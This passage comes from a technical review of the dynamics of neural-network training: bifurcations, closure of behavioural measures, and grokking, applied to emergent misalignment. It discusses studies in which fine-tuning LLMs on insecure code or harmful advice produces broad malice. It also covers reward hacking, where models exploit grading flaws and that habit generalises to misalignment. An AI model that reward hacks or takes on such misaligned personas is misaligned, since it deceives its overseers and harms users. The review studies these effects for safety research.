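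Being at the edge also doesn't explain why a trait changed at one particular step, because a network can reach the edge early and stay there for most of training. Researchers could test for a connection by varying the learning rate. Halving it doubles the critical sharpness, so a behavioral change that depends on reaching the edge should occur when the sharpness reaches the new value, or not at all if it never does. A change that depends only on how far the weights have traveled should take about twice as many steps.

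### When training can produce a Hopf bifurcation

A Hopf bifurcation needs a pair of complex eigenvalues, which gradient flow can't have because the Hessian is symmetric. For two weights, the Hessian has the form

[p q; q r],

and its eigenvalues are (p + r)/2 ± √((p − r)²/4 + q²). The expression under the root can't be negative, so both eigenvalues are real, as they are for a symmetric matrix of any size. Gradient descent has no Hopf bifurcation from a resting state either, since its multipliers 1 − ηλ are also real and can leave the stable range only at +1 or −1.

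Momentum introduces complex multipliers, but not the bifurcation. In heavy-ball momentum, each step adds a fraction β of the previous one. On a quadratic loss with curvature λ, the multipliers z satisfy

z² − (1 + β − ηλ)z + β = 0.

The product of the two solutions is β. If they are complex, they have the same absolute value, which must be √β. For the usual β = 0.9 this is about 0.95, so the oscillation shrinks by about 5% at every step. With η = 0.01, all curvatures between about 0.26 and 379.7 give these damped oscillations. The resting state loses stability only at λ = 2(1 + β)/η = 380, where one multiplier is −1, which is again the condition for a flip. The calculation uses only the curvature at the resting state, so it also holds near a minimum of a loss that isn't quadratic.

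Two agents that train against each other can have a Hopf bifurcation, because each follows the gradient of its own loss. Suppose one agent adjusts x to lower

L₁ = xy − mx²/2 + x⁴/4 + x²y²/2

while the other adjusts y to lower

L₂ = −xy − my²/2 + y⁴/4 + x²y²/2.

Gradient flow gives dx/dt = mx − y − x(x² + y²) and dy/dt = x + my − y(x² + y²). At the origin, the matrix of this system is [m −1; 1 m], which is not symmetric and has eigenvalues m ± i. In terms of the distance r from the origin, the equations become dr/dt = mr − r³, with the angle advancing at a constant rate. This is the Hopf normal form. When m is negative, the agents spiral in to rest at the origin, and when m is positive, they settle into a cycle of radius √m. With finite steps, the cycle starts slightly earlier, at m ≈ −0.005 for a learning rate of 0.01.

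If both agents minimized the same loss, the matrix would be symmetric again and the cycle would be impossible. Anyone fitting a Hopf equation to training data should therefore first check whether the update is the gradient of a single fixed function.

### A gap among recent updates

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, proposes a way to locate transitions without computing the Hessian. The method takes the last few changes in the weights, usually ten, finds the directions along which they vary, and ranks those directions by strength (σ₁, σ₂, σ₃ and so on). Xu claims that learning undergoes a transition when a gap between the leading strengths opens or collapses, and that at most three directions lead at any time.

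Xu's main evidence comes from grokking on small tasks, such as modular arithmetic, bracket matching (Dyck) and translating commands into actions (SCAN). All 24 runs with weight decay grokked, and the gap between the second and third strengths shrank in each of them. The gap also shrank in one of the 24 runs without weight decay. On average, it shrank 33-fold for Dyck, 43-fold for SCAN and 40-fold for single arithmetic tasks.

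These two groups differ in weight decay as well as in grokking, so the comparison can't separate the two. *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026) includes a better control, six runs with weight decay on operations that the network did not grok. Only one of these had a comparable decline. Weight decay still has a large role in the signal. According to *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026), on Dyck the gradient supplied 97.6% of the movement along the leading direction before grokking and 5.3% at grokking, and weight decay supplied the rest. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) gives the same 33-fold and 43-fold averages, so it probably describes the same runs and doesn't add independent support.

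The finding of at most three leading directions is weaker than it appears. The Dyck analysis used windows of three updates, which leaves only two places where a gap could be. For language models, Xu sometimes places the gap where the ratio correlates best with validation loss, so a high correlation is unsurprising. A test that Xu calls causal compared each direction's predicted contribution with a first-order estimate of its effect. Unlike Honarvar's experiment, it did not block any direction and retrain. The evidence that wide gaps tend to narrow, another prediction, was inconclusive, with a correlation of +0.08 where the theory predicts a negative one.

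The most damaging evidence comes from Xu's own follow-up, *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in* (Xu, 2026). A detector based on the ratio σ₂/σ₃ fired in all 15 grokking runs of a two-layer network whose units square their input, and in none of the 15 controls. When ReLU units replaced the squaring units, the network still grokked, but the detector fired in none of the 15 runs, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier paper's claim that the framework applies to any architecture. Even in the squaring network, the detector fired only after the transition, about 35 epochs (passes through the data) after test accuracy had reached 99%. With windows of five or ten updates, it also fired in every control run tested.

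The theory is also ambiguous about which directions dominate the updates. Xu first assumes that they align with the top Hessian eigenvectors, citing Gur-Ari and colleagues, but then derives that when the gradient is spread evenly, a direction's strength is proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is its curvature. By that formula, a direction with curvature 1 would be ten times as strong as one with curvature 100, so the dominant directions would be flat ones. The derivation agrees better with the steep-only and bulk-only experiments than the assumption does. But the gap between dominant and other directions reflects how far the weights have recently moved along each, whereas the center manifold theorem requires a gap between the rates at which disturbances decay. A direction can dominate ten successive updates because the gradient pushes steadily along it, even if no mode is near a threshold.

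## Whether a quantity that tracks behavior determines its own change

Suppose a behavior direction reliably measures malice in one model. Averaging the readings along that direction over a fixed set of prompts gives one number, m, for each saved checkpoint. A normal form for m requires closure, meaning that the rate at which m changes depends only on m and the control parameters. An accurate measurement doesn't guarantee this. Two checkpoints with the same m can differ in other ways that affect how fast m changes, just as two rooms with the same air temperature can cool at different rates because one has colder walls.

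### Equal readings, different speeds

Under gradient flow, the chain rule gives the rate of change of m as

dm/dt = −∇m·∇L,

where ∇m lists how strongly m responds to each weight and ∇L is the gradient of the loss. Both depend on all the weights. So m has closure only if this product is the same for every setting of the weights that gives the same m. *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this condition and illustrates it with the two-weight network, whose output factor is ab. If the correct factor is 2, the weights (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) both give 1, but the factor rises at rate 2 from the first and 4.25 from the second. The earlier reduction of this network to one variable worked because it assumed a = b, which leaves only one positive pair of weights for each output.

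Adding K = a² + b² as a second variable alongside u = ab gives a pair that determines its own rates of change: du/dt = K(2 − u) and dK/dt = 4u(2 − u). But this description has two variables, as many as the network has weights.

Larger networks can allow better reductions. Wang and colleagues reduced a network with 240 hidden ReLU units and 720 weights, trained on three examples, to 15 averages over groups of units. The reduced equations matched the network's outputs to about 13 decimal places. They hold as long as no unit switches on or off for any training example, and they describe the outputs on those three examples only. Reproducing this kind of network's output for every possible input takes at least two thirds as many variables as there are weights. Tracking a single trait is much less demanding than reproducing the whole function, but emergent misalignment appears on questions outside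 the training data, where a reduction built from the training examples may not help.

### What becomes of the variables left out

A system with one hidden variable shows what goes wrong without closure:

dm/dt = z

dz/dt = −z + c.

Here m is the measured trait, z is a hidden variable, and c is a control, such as the share of harmful training data. For example, two checkpoints, A and B, could both have m = 1 and c = 0.2, but z has already settled at 0.2 in A and is 1.2 in B.

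| Time | m from checkpoint A | m from checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.83 |
| 3 | 1.60 | 2.55 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

No equation in m and c alone can produce both columns, because both start from the same values of m and c. After about three time units, z is close to 0.2 in both models and m rises at nearly the same rate, but the gap of 1 remains.

The Mori–Zwanzig formalism, a method from statistical physics, describes what happens in general when someone drops variables. Ma, Wang and E (2018), in *Model Reduction with Memory and the Machine Learning of Dynamical Systems*, derive it for a linear system. With one kept and one hidden variable, let dm/dt = am + bz and dz/dt = gm − kz. Solving the second equation for z and substituting the result into the first gives

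dm/dt = am + bg∫₀ᵗ e^(−k(t−s)) m(s) ds + bz(0)e^(−kt).

The first term depends on the present value of m. The second is memory, a weighted sum of m's past values. The third depends on the initial value of z, and looks like noise if that value is unknown. In the example with checkpoints A and B, the hidden variable responds to the control c instead of m, so the memory term depends on past values of c.

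The constant k determines how long m's past continues to affect it. If k is 0.001, the effect lasts about 1,000 time units. If z settles much faster than m changes, which is the case of a spectral gap, the memory term is approximately (bg/k)m and the equation closes again. An optimizer's momentum is a harmless hidden variable because, at the usual setting of 0.9, it fades within a few dozen steps. Nearly flat directions in the bulk cause more trouble because a displacement along them can last for the rest of training.

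Nonlinear systems have the same three kinds of term. The exact memory term contains as much information as the variables it replaces, so computing it saves no work, but an approximation is sometimes enough. Ma and colleagues kept 16 of 256 components of a chaotic wave equation and trained a small network to estimate the effect of the rest from the last 20 time steps, with an error of about 1%. Leaving the memory term out is riskier. *Renormalized Reduced Order Models with Memory for Long Time Prediction* (2017) reports cases where the term is very small and a simulation without it is still inaccurate.

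In some simple learning problems, a fixed set of quantities does determine its own change. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2022), in *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD*, prove that a fixed set of summary statistics follows its own equation as the number of weights grows, provided that the statistics' rates of change come to depend only on the statistics themselves. They suggest starting with the statistic of interest and adding others until the set meets this condition. They needed 22 statistics for a noisy version of XOR, a standard small problem that a network without a hidden layer can't solve.

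Their theorem assumes that every training step uses a new example. When training reuses examples, the weights already depend on them, and *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) needs memory terms to describe the result. Fine-tuning with a single pass through the data avoids this source of memory, but not the others.

### Extrapolating reinforcement learning

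The most encouraging evidence for a simple law of motion comes from reinforcement learning. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, studied models with 7 to 32 billion weights. At each checkpoint, they reduced the change in every weight matrix to an enlarged rank-one part, as in Ye and colleagues' experiment. They fitted a straight line between the resulting vector and the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of math problems. They then used the line to predict the vector for full accuracy and added the corresponding update to the original model.

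They tested the forecasts on Qwen3-8B-Base with three reinforcement-learning algorithms. The table gives average scores on six benchmarks for two of them.

| Algorithm | After 40% of training | Extrapolated from that point | After full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 46.3 | 53.3 | 53.4 |
| RLOO | 46.4 | 48.5 | 50.8 |

Extrapolation produced nearly all the remaining improvement for DAPO, about half for RLOO, and an amount in between for GRPO. When extrapolating from 10% of training, it produced less than half for all three algorithms. Cai and colleagues report that the method keeps more than 96% of the final performance with 40% of the training, but that percentage includes the performance the model had already reached before extrapolation.

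They also report an average R² of 0.914 for the straight-line fits, where 1 is a perfect fit. This is weaker evidence than the forecasts. The vectors have thousands of entries, and with far fewer checkpoints than entries, this type of fit can have an R² close to 1 even on unrelated random vectors, unless R² is measured on checkpoints left out of the fit.

More importantly, the line relates a model's weights to its accuracy but doesn't include time. Closure would require a rule for how fast the weights move from any given position. The target is also defined relative to the fully trained model's accuracy, so the forecast depends on a number known only after training ends.

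Even a path that is straight in time would give little information about sudden change. Checkpoint A in the example moves along a straight line, and extrapolating it works perfectly, but the slope is specific to that run and is wrong for checkpoint B. A model with a constant rate of change also has no resting state, so it has no threshold at which a resting state could lose stability. A line fitted before a bifurcation would therefore fail to predict it.

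Cai and colleagues found no such regularity in supervised fine-tuning or in distillation (training a model on another model's answers). That limits how far their result applies to emergent misalignment, which researchers have produced mostly with supervised fine-tuning.

### Traits that appear in sequence

A single m also has to represent the whole change in behavior. Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment*, tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and mathematical data, each in a normal, a mildly harmful and a strongly harmful version. Every two training steps, a judge model gave the fine-tuned model's answers separate scores from 0 to 100 for hallucination (making up facts) and malice.

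With harmful medical data, hallucination rose from step 2, while malice began to rise only at steps 14 to 16. By step 20, malice had reached 31 in the mild version and 47 in the strong one. With harmful mathematical data, hallucination passed 60 but malice stayed below 1. The study reports that hallucination led malice by 18 to 22 checkpoints in the medical runs, which would be 36 to 44 steps, but the onset times imply a lead of only six or seven checkpoints.

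The order in which the traits appear doesn't alone prove there are two variables, because one hidden quantity could raise hallucination at a low level and malice at a higher one. The mathematical runs are harder to explain this way, because the model hallucinated heavily without becoming malicious. At the least, the relation between the two traits depends on the data, so a combined "misalignment" score would give the same number to models in different states.

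These runs also allow a test that needs no new training. If the controls are constant, a closed equation in m alone can't make m rise and then fall, because it allows only one direction of change at each value of m. Park and colleagues report that malice peaked between checkpoints 15 and 40 of more than 200. If the score then fell by more than its measurement noise, malice alone doesn't determine its own change, unless a changing learning rate explains the fall. Less coherent answers might also have lowered the score, since coherence dropped by about a quarter on the prompts that tested for malice.

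### When the reading and the conduct part ways

In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) compare m with behavior more directly. They trained LoRA adapters for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code five times, changing only the random seed. Four of the models became broadly misaligned. The fifth gave misaligned answers 0.12% of the time, the same as a model trained on secure code. Yet its activations had moved 6.6 units along the misalignment direction, compared with an average of 7.9 across the five runs and 2.0 for the secure-code model. Someone who measured only m would have expected this model to be misaligned like the others.

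The measurement also depends on which answers it uses. Drake and Eberstadt measured those movements on the same answers they had used to derive the direction. On answers collected without any misaligned data, the adapters had moved slightly the other way, although models trained on insecure code still scored higher than those trained on secure code.

Changing the reading during fine-tuning on bad medical advice, by subtracting the direction from the activations throughout, made the model more misaligned when it was then tested without the subtraction. Misaligned answers rose from 19.2% to 28.4%, and in a 7-billion-weight model they rose from 24.2% to 49.7%. Subtracting random vectors of the same length caused no increase. Training probably pushed the weights further along the direction to make up for the subtraction, and this extra push remained when the subtraction stopped. Nadaf's experiment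 had the opposite result, perhaps because it deleted everything along the chosen directions, which leaves the weights no way to compensate.

Adding the direction while training on insecure code had no lasting effect. When all the weights were trainable, the misalignment rate was 0.50% with or without the addition. These results don't strictly rule out closure, because an equation for m could include the steering strength as another control. But they do mean that a direction's effect on a finished model is a poor guide to its role in training.

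### Narrow and general solutions

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) finds that a model can learn to give bad medical advice without becoming misaligned in other areas, but that ordinary fine-tuning on such advice tends to produce general misalignment. To obtain the narrow solution, the researchers added a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far one set of predicted probabilities has moved from another. The general solution reached a lower loss, held up better when perturbed, and had more influence on the model's predictions for pretraining text. The researchers conclude that the general solution is more efficient and more stable.

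A solution can be robust to perturbation without being an attractor. A system returns to an attractor after a disturbance, but a solution can be robust simply because displacing the weights hardly changes the loss, in which case nothing pulls them back. Robustness therefore doesn't show that training is falling into the larger of two attractors. Comparing losses isn't enough to predict the state either, since training in the three-weight network stayed in the learned state even after another state had the lower loss.

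The penalty also changes the system by adding a term to the function that training minimizes. Testing whether the narrow solution is an attractor of ordinary fine-tuning therefore requires removing the penalty and continuing to train on the same data. There may be two attractors if the model stays narrow, but if it drifts toward general misalignment, the penalty was keeping it narrow.

Which solution is easier also varies. In Drake and Eberstadt's runs on insecure code, training all the weights led to narrow behavior without any penalty. This produced 0.3% misaligned answers, compared with 3.4% for rank-32 adapters.

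### Whether the available dimension changes the outcome

Drake and Eberstadt's comparison is relevant to the few-modes argument that is based on training inside a small slice of weight space. Extending that argument to ordinary training requires assuming that restricting the dimension leaves the behavior roughly unchanged.

Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, suspected instead that a model with few trainable directions may be unable to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so it strengthens a malicious character it already has. If so, misalignment should be low at very small adapter ranks, where the model learns little, and low again at large ranks, where it can learn the skill directly. Cundy fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three random seeds for each. The loss on new examples of insecure code fell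 steadily as rank increased, while average misalignment peaked at a rank of about 50.

The effect was small, with misalignment rates of around 2%, and most of it came from two questions. Cundy also stored the model's weights at lower precision for ranks above 192, so those runs differ from the others in precision as well as rank. Misalignment remained above zero at high ranks, so restricting the rank can't be the only cause.

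Drake and Eberstadt found a stronger trend in the general-purpose version of the model, with no peak at intermediate ranks. Misalignment fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64, with one run per rank. At a lower learning rate, the rank-1 adapter learned nothing, which may be why Cundy's smallest ranks showed little misalignment. Higher ranks also fitted the training data better, so Drake and Eberstadt attribute the trend to rank and amount of learning together. Models with 7 and 14 billion weights showed no such trend.

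Models trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 25% of the time with adapters and 22% with full fine-tuning, so the restriction made little difference. How well a low-dimensional slice represents ordinary training therefore depends on the data. For insecure code, the slice could suggest a sudden change that doesn't happen in full training.

### Matching checkpoints

The direct test of closure is to bring several copies of a model to the same value of m by different routes, then train them all on the same data in the same order, with the same learning rate. The optimizer's momentum should be reset to zero when this shared training begins, since it would otherwise carry over some of the history. To reach the same m, one copy could learn from a mixture with a little harmful advice, another from purely harmful advice for a shorter time, and a third could overshoot the value and return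 by training on good advice. The direction and the prompts used to measure m must stay fixed.

Before the longer runs, a researcher can do a check that takes less compute. At each matched checkpoint, they can compute ∇m·∇L on the same large batch, or take one optimizer step and measure the change in m. If the results differ between checkpoints by more than measurement error, m does not determine its own change, and the longer runs are needed only to find out how long the difference lasts.

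Those runs need to be repeated. With 800 answers and a misalignment rate of 20%, sampling error alone is about 1.4 percentage points, and repeated runs in Drake and Eberstadt's 7-billion-weight model varied by about 2.5 points. If the runs here vary as much, ten continuations per history would give the average gap between two histories a standard error of about 1.1 points. The reading m is continuous and probably less noisy than the misalignment rate, but the test should record both because they can differ widely.

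The data must also match in format and length, not only in content. Li and colleagues reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5% just by rewriting training examples in a different format, such as turning advice into code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternated harmful and harmless training and traced most of an apparently rapid recovery to the harmless answers being longer.

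*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) provides some indirect evidence that history matters little. None of the 29 learning-rate schedules it tried on one model and one kind of data improved broad alignment without raising the training loss. But the paper was searching for improvements, so it doesn't show that models with the same loss are equally aligned, nor did it match the models partway through training.

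If matched copies separate briefly and then move at the same rate, the hidden variables settle quickly, and an equation in m may work over longer periods. If the copies keep moving at different rates, the equation needs at least one more variable, and researchers can look for a measurement that predicts which copy moves faster. If the copies stay together for every history tried, researchers can estimate the equation from the same runs by plotting the rate of change of m against m. The plot shows where the rate is zero and whether nearby values of m move toward that point or away from it.

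## Whether sudden changes in behavior are bifurcations

A sudden rise in a measured trait need not be a bifurcation, even when the trait's current value determines how it changes. At least five processes can produce an abrupt curve, and they can all look much the same on a plot of behavior against training steps.

In a bifurcation, a control parameter crosses a threshold. In escape from an unstable point, the control parameters stay fixed, and the network starts at that point and slowly leaves it, as the two-weight linear network did. In a noise-driven jump, two stable states coexist, and a chance run of mini-batches carries the network over the barrier from one to the other.

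A change in the training data can make behavior jump even when the system has no barrier or unstable point. Suppose a trait m follows dm/dt = c − m, where c is the share of harmful training data. If c switches from 0 to 1, m moves steadily toward its new value, going from 10% to 90% of it in 2.2 time units. A change may also look sudden because the measure of behavior rises steeply in response to a smooth underlying change.

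A good fit to a curve is weak evidence of what caused a sudden change, because several mechanisms may produce the same curve. *Phase-Transitional Scaling* reports that an S-shaped curve described the emergence of abilities in 47 of 48 comparisons, and connects that curve to three theories, including noise-driven barrier crossing.

### A smooth change seen through a steep readout

Suppose a hidden quantity m rises steadily from 0 to 1 over 1,000 training steps, and the model misbehaves with probability

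p = 1 / (1 + e^(−20(m − 0.5))).

| Step | m | Probability of misbehavior | Log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.005% | −10 |
| 250 | 0.25 | 0.7% | −5 |
| 390 | 0.39 | 10% | −2.2 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 50% | 0 |
| 610 | 0.61 | 90% | 2.2 |
| 750 | 0.75 | 99.3% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 99.995% | 10 |

The rate of misbehavior goes from 10% to 90% in 220 steps, although m moves at constant speed and its dynamics have no threshold. The log-odds of misbehavior rise in a straight line, which would show that the change is smooth. But a researcher can't estimate them early on by counting answers, because at step 100 the model misbehaves only about once in 3,000 answers. Computing the probability of a fixed harmful answer from the model's token probabilities avoids this problem.

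Scores on tests that require a whole answer to be correct rise steeply in the same way. If errors in the digits of a 40-digit sum are independent, raising a model's accuracy per digit from 90% to 99% raises its accuracy on whole sums from 1.5% to 67%. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this objection in 2023 to reports that large language models suddenly acquire new abilities. When they switched to continuous measures, most of the jumps disappeared.

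Hong and Hong (2025) try to answer the objection in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*. They trained a model with 3.6 million weights to write Shakespeare one character at a time, and found an abrupt change in its vocabulary that the loss curve did not show. They argue that the objection does not apply to vocabulary statistics because these are continuous. But a word counts as correct only if all its letters are, so the number of correct words can rise sharply while accuracy per letter improves gradually. For five-letter words, raising the accuracy per letter from 80% to 95% raises the share of correct words from 33% to 77%.

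### What each explanation predicts

One way to tell these explanations apart is to disturb the system slightly and time its recovery. In the fold dx/dt = m − x², where m is the control parameter, a small disturbance of the stable state decays at rate 2√m. Recovery therefore slows as m approaches 0, which physicists call critical slowing down. The disturbance shrinks by a factor of e in 2.5 time units when m = 0.04, and in 25 when m = 0.0004. Random fluctuations also accumulate when recovery is slow, so their variance is ten times as large at m = 0.0004 as at m = 0.04.

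| Explanation | Recovery time | Variance | Hysteresis | Results across random seeds | Scaling near the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle bifurcation | Lengthens | Grows | None | One peak, or mirror-image peaks | New state grows as m or √m |
| Fold | Lengthens | Grows | Yes | Two peaks where both states exist | Recovery rate falls as √m |
| Escape from an unstable point | No recovery, because disturbances grow | Grows as runs leave at different times | None | Two peaks until the last runs leave | None in a control; delay depends on the start |
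| Noise-driven jump | Little change | Little change within each state | Yes, if the sweep is faster than the jumps | Two peaks whose sizes shift over time | Log of waiting time rises with barrier height divided by noise |
| Change in the data | No change | No change | Only a lag, which shrinks in slower sweeps | One peak | None; the jump follows the data |
| Steep readout | No change in the hidden quantity | Peaks mid-rise in the behavior only | None | Two peaks if runs differ enough | None; log-odds change smoothly |

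Two of these signatures can mislead. A yes-or-no behavior with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is largest at 50%, so its variance rises and falls during any transition. In the readout example, the distribution of the behavior across seeds can also have two peaks even though the distribution of m has only one. This happens midway through the rise if the standard deviation of m across runs is above about 0.07. Both problems are reasons to record a continuous internal reading alongside the behavior.

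Slow recovery by itself is also weak evidence of a bifurcation, because a displacement along the nearly flat directions of the bulk always decays slowly. A researcher would need to find that recovery along a direction that affects the behavior gets slower as the change approaches.

*Early warning signals for capabilities during training*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that only continuous transitions give this kind of warning, because in an abrupt transition a different valley of the landscape becomes the lowest and neither valley has to flatten first. This is right if noise lets the system switch as soon as the other valley is lower. With little noise, as in the three-weight linear network, training stays in its valley until that valley vanishes in a fold. The valley flattens before it vanishes, so an abrupt change can still come with a warning.

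### Retraining cycles in emergent misalignment

Rao and colleagues ran an experiment close to a hysteresis test for emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and safe answers to the same 6,000 financial questions. Some runs used the order risky, safe, risky, and others used safe, risky, safe. One setup trained a single rank-1 adapter, and another trained rank-32 adapters throughout the network. To measure misalignment, they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions. They counted an answer as misaligned if a judge model scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

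In the bad–good–bad runs, misalignment rose sharply during the first bad phase, fell within about 40 examples of the good phase, and stayed low when the harmful training resumed. Taken at face value, this means the effect of the harmful data depends strongly on the model's training history, since the same data misaligned a fresh model but not one that had been through a good phase.

But when Rao and colleagues matched the two sets of answers in length, they could misalign the realigned model again, and they saw similar trends with medical advice. Much of the apparent resistance therefore came from the data, so the resistance is not good evidence of a second stable state.

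Even with matched lengths, a cycle like this can't establish hysteresis. In the example dm/dt = c − m, m lags behind c, so switching c back and forth also makes m depend on its recent past. A better test would hold the share of harmful data at an intermediate value, such as 50%, and train an aligned copy and a misaligned copy on it until both stop changing. If they settle at different levels of misalignment, there are two states, but if they converge, the earlier difference was a lag.

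Rao and colleagues also looked for a transition inside the adapters. At each step they drew one vector from the adapter's current position to its position five steps earlier, and another to its position five steps later. The cosine between the two is −1 if the adapter is moving in a straight line and +1 if it has just reversed. Earlier work on emergent misalignment had reported a sharp turn. In the rank-1 runs, the cosine spiked near step 200 of the first phase, but the spike did not match the change in behavior, and there was no such spike in the later phases. The cosine rose and fell in waves throughout, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

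This is a negative result for one model and mostly one dataset. With 400 answers per checkpoint, a misalignment rate of 20% has a sampling error of 2 percentage points. A transition could also occur in the activations without causing a turn in the adapter's path. And because the judge uses a cutoff of 30, a modest shift in the underlying scores could move many answers across it at once. Park and colleagues found that hallucination appears before malice, which is another reason to doubt that a single transition produces all of the misbehavior.

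### When a model produces its own training data

In reinforcement learning, the data can change without anyone changing it, because the model trains on its own answers. This matters for reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task. Rao and colleagues cite research in which reward hacking on harmless tasks generalized to broader misalignment.

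In the simplest case, a model either hacks, with probability p, or does the task honestly, and hacking earns one extra unit of reward. If training adjusts the log-odds of hacking along the gradient of the expected reward, then

dp/dt = p²(1 − p)².

A model that starts out hacking 0.1% of the time needs about 1,010 time units to reach 50%, but only 27 to go from 10% to 90%. It learns slowly at first because it rarely produces a hack that could be rewarded. The sudden rise is an escape from an unstable point, with no change in any control parameter. A model that starts at 1% reaches 50% after 108 time units, so starting ten times lower makes the wait almost ten times as long. In the linear network, each tenfold reduction in the starting value only added a fixed delay.

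Suppose a misalignment score jumps at the same moment as reward hacking. The coincidence is useful for monitoring, but it does not show that misalignment crossed a threshold of its own. Misalignment could be rising in proportion to the number of hacks in the training data, or both changes could have a common cause. To test for a separate threshold, a researcher could train several copies of the model, each with a different fixed share of hacked answers. If final misalignment rose sharply above a certain share, the rise would be hard to attribute to the timing of the hacks, although it could still come from a score that turns a small change in the model into a large one.

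### Grokking near a critical point

Grokking, or delayed generalization, is probably the best-studied sudden change in training. Its cause is disputed even in models simple enough to solve.

Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*, produced grokking in a classifier with no hidden layer. They drew N random points in d dimensions and gave them all the same label. The model computes S·x + b, where x is the point, S is a list of d weights and b is a single number. The model generalizes only if b outweighs S·x, so that every possible point gets the same label. It overfits when S is fitted to the accidental positions of the training points.

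For large datasets, the outcome depends on whether d/N is above or below 1/2. Above 1/2, some plane through the origin has all the training points on one side. S and b then grow together, and the model never generalizes perfectly. Below 1/2, there is almost certainly no such plane, so S settles at a finite value while b keeps growing, and accuracy on new points approaches 100%. Just below 1/2, S settles at a large value, and b takes a very long time to outgrow S because b grows only as the logarithm of time.

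Beck and colleagues also solve a version with two training points, which gives a sense of the delay. Write r for d/N. Measured relative to the spread of the data, S settles at

ln(1/(1 − 2r)) / (2(1 − r)).

This is 1.3 for r = 0.4, 3.8 for r = 0.49 and 6.2 for r = 0.499. For 95% accuracy on new points, b must be 1.64 times as large. If S settles quickly, that takes roughly 10, 1,000 and 50,000 time units.

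This model has a critical point, but its control parameter, the ratio of dimensions to examples, stays fixed during training, so the network doesn't cross a threshold when accuracy rises. Accuracy rises because the network moves away from an unstable solution. The delay before the rise is long because, near the critical point, that solution is only slightly unstable. The model also doesn't quite fit the center manifold theorem, since b grows forever and the system has no resting state.

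The delay requires strong noise in the data as well as a ratio near 1/2. Beck and colleagues conjecture that other cases of grokking also happen near a critical point, though not necessarily the same one. One could test the conjecture by checking how the delay grows as the amount of data approaches the suspected threshold. Žunkovič and Ilievski (2024), in *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, derive exact scaling exponents and the distribution of grokking times for two other solvable models. With these results, such a test is much stricter than comparing the shapes of curves.

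### Grokking as a noise-driven jump

*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) proposes that the network is stuck in a stable but worse state until mini-batch noise moves it out. Ersoy and Wiesner trained a linear network with two hidden layers and 170 weights on data with two signals. As in the three-weight network, weight decay allows two stable states to coexist. Here, the network has learned one signal in the first state and both in the second.

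From a random start, the network learned both signals in about 10 epochs. When Ersoy and Wiesner started it in the state with only one signal, it stayed there for about 5,500 epochs and then abruptly learned the other. From the state with neither signal, it took more than 10,000 epochs to learn both, one at a time.

The usual gap between training and test error also appeared with only 25 training examples, lasted about 1,500 epochs, and then nearly closed. The network couldn't memorize its training data because it is a linear model and the task is noisy. Memorization may therefore not be essential to this kind of delay.

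The theory predicts an exponential law for the average waiting time τ:

ln τ = constant + E/T.

E is the barrier height, and T is the noise strength, which is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Ersoy and Wiesner varied the learning rate tenfold and found the predicted straight line, with an R² of 0.991.

The slope of this line also bears on whether one variable is enough. It implies a barrier of about 0.15, while the barrier along the easiest path between the two states is only 0.003. Ersoy and Wiesner attribute the difference to the other 169 directions, which affect how often noise causes an escape. A one-variable equation along the easiest path would then give a badly wrong waiting time, because the waiting time depends exponentially on the barrier. But they state the noise strength only up to a constant of proportionality, and the size of the discrepancy depends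 on that constant.

The paper also reports its weight decay inconsistently, as 0.32 in the text and 0.03 in a caption. For a signal of strength 0.8, the weaker of the two, the paper's threshold formula implies that the trapped state has the lower loss once weight decay exceeds about 0.295. At 0.32, noise would therefore be moving the network toward the state with higher loss.

A bigger gap in the argument is that Ersoy and Wiesner put the network in the trap themselves. The network did not get stuck when it began from a random start, so the experiment shows that noise-driven escape can look like grokking, but not that ordinary training enters such a trap. They suggest that the name "grokking" may cover several phenomena. They also mention an earlier theory with a different kind of barrier, based on entropy, and a later study that found no such barrier and proposed slow relaxation like that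 of glass.

Varying the batch size could separate the two main accounts. If noise drives the jump, the delay should grow exponentially with batch size. If E/T is 2 at a batch size of 64, doubling the batch size multiplies the delay by about 7, and doubling it again multiplies it by another 55. If the network is only lingering near an unstable solution, larger batches should make much less difference. Varying the batch size is a cleaner test than varying the learning rate, which also changes how far the weights move at each step. Beck and colleagues' classifier groks under full-batch gradient descent, which has no mini-batch noise.

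### Measurements of entropy and gradient dimension

Two papers from 2026 look for a single number that marks the transition in networks that grok from an ordinary start. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, measure how evenly a network's activations vary across the d available directions. If pₖ is the share of the variance along direction k, their entropy is

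H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ / ln d.

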